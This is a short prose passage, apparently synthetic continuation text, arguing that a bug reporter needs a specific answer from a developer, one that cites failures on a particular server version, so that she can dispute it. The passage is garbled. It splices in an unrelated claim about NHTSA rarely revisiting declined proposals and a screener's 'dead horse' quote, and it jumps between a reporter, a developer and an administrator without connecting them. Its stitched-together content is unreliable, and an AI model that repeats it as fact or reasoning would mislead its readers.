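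Finally, the reporter needs an answer specific enough to dispute. NHTSA rarely returned to proposals it had declined, and one of its screeners compared resubmitting them to "beating a dead horse". If the developer told the administrator that the model had failed ten times on a particular version of the server, she could reply that her server ran an older version, or that ten attempts were too few. She would have nothing to add if the developer said only that it could not reproduce her result.
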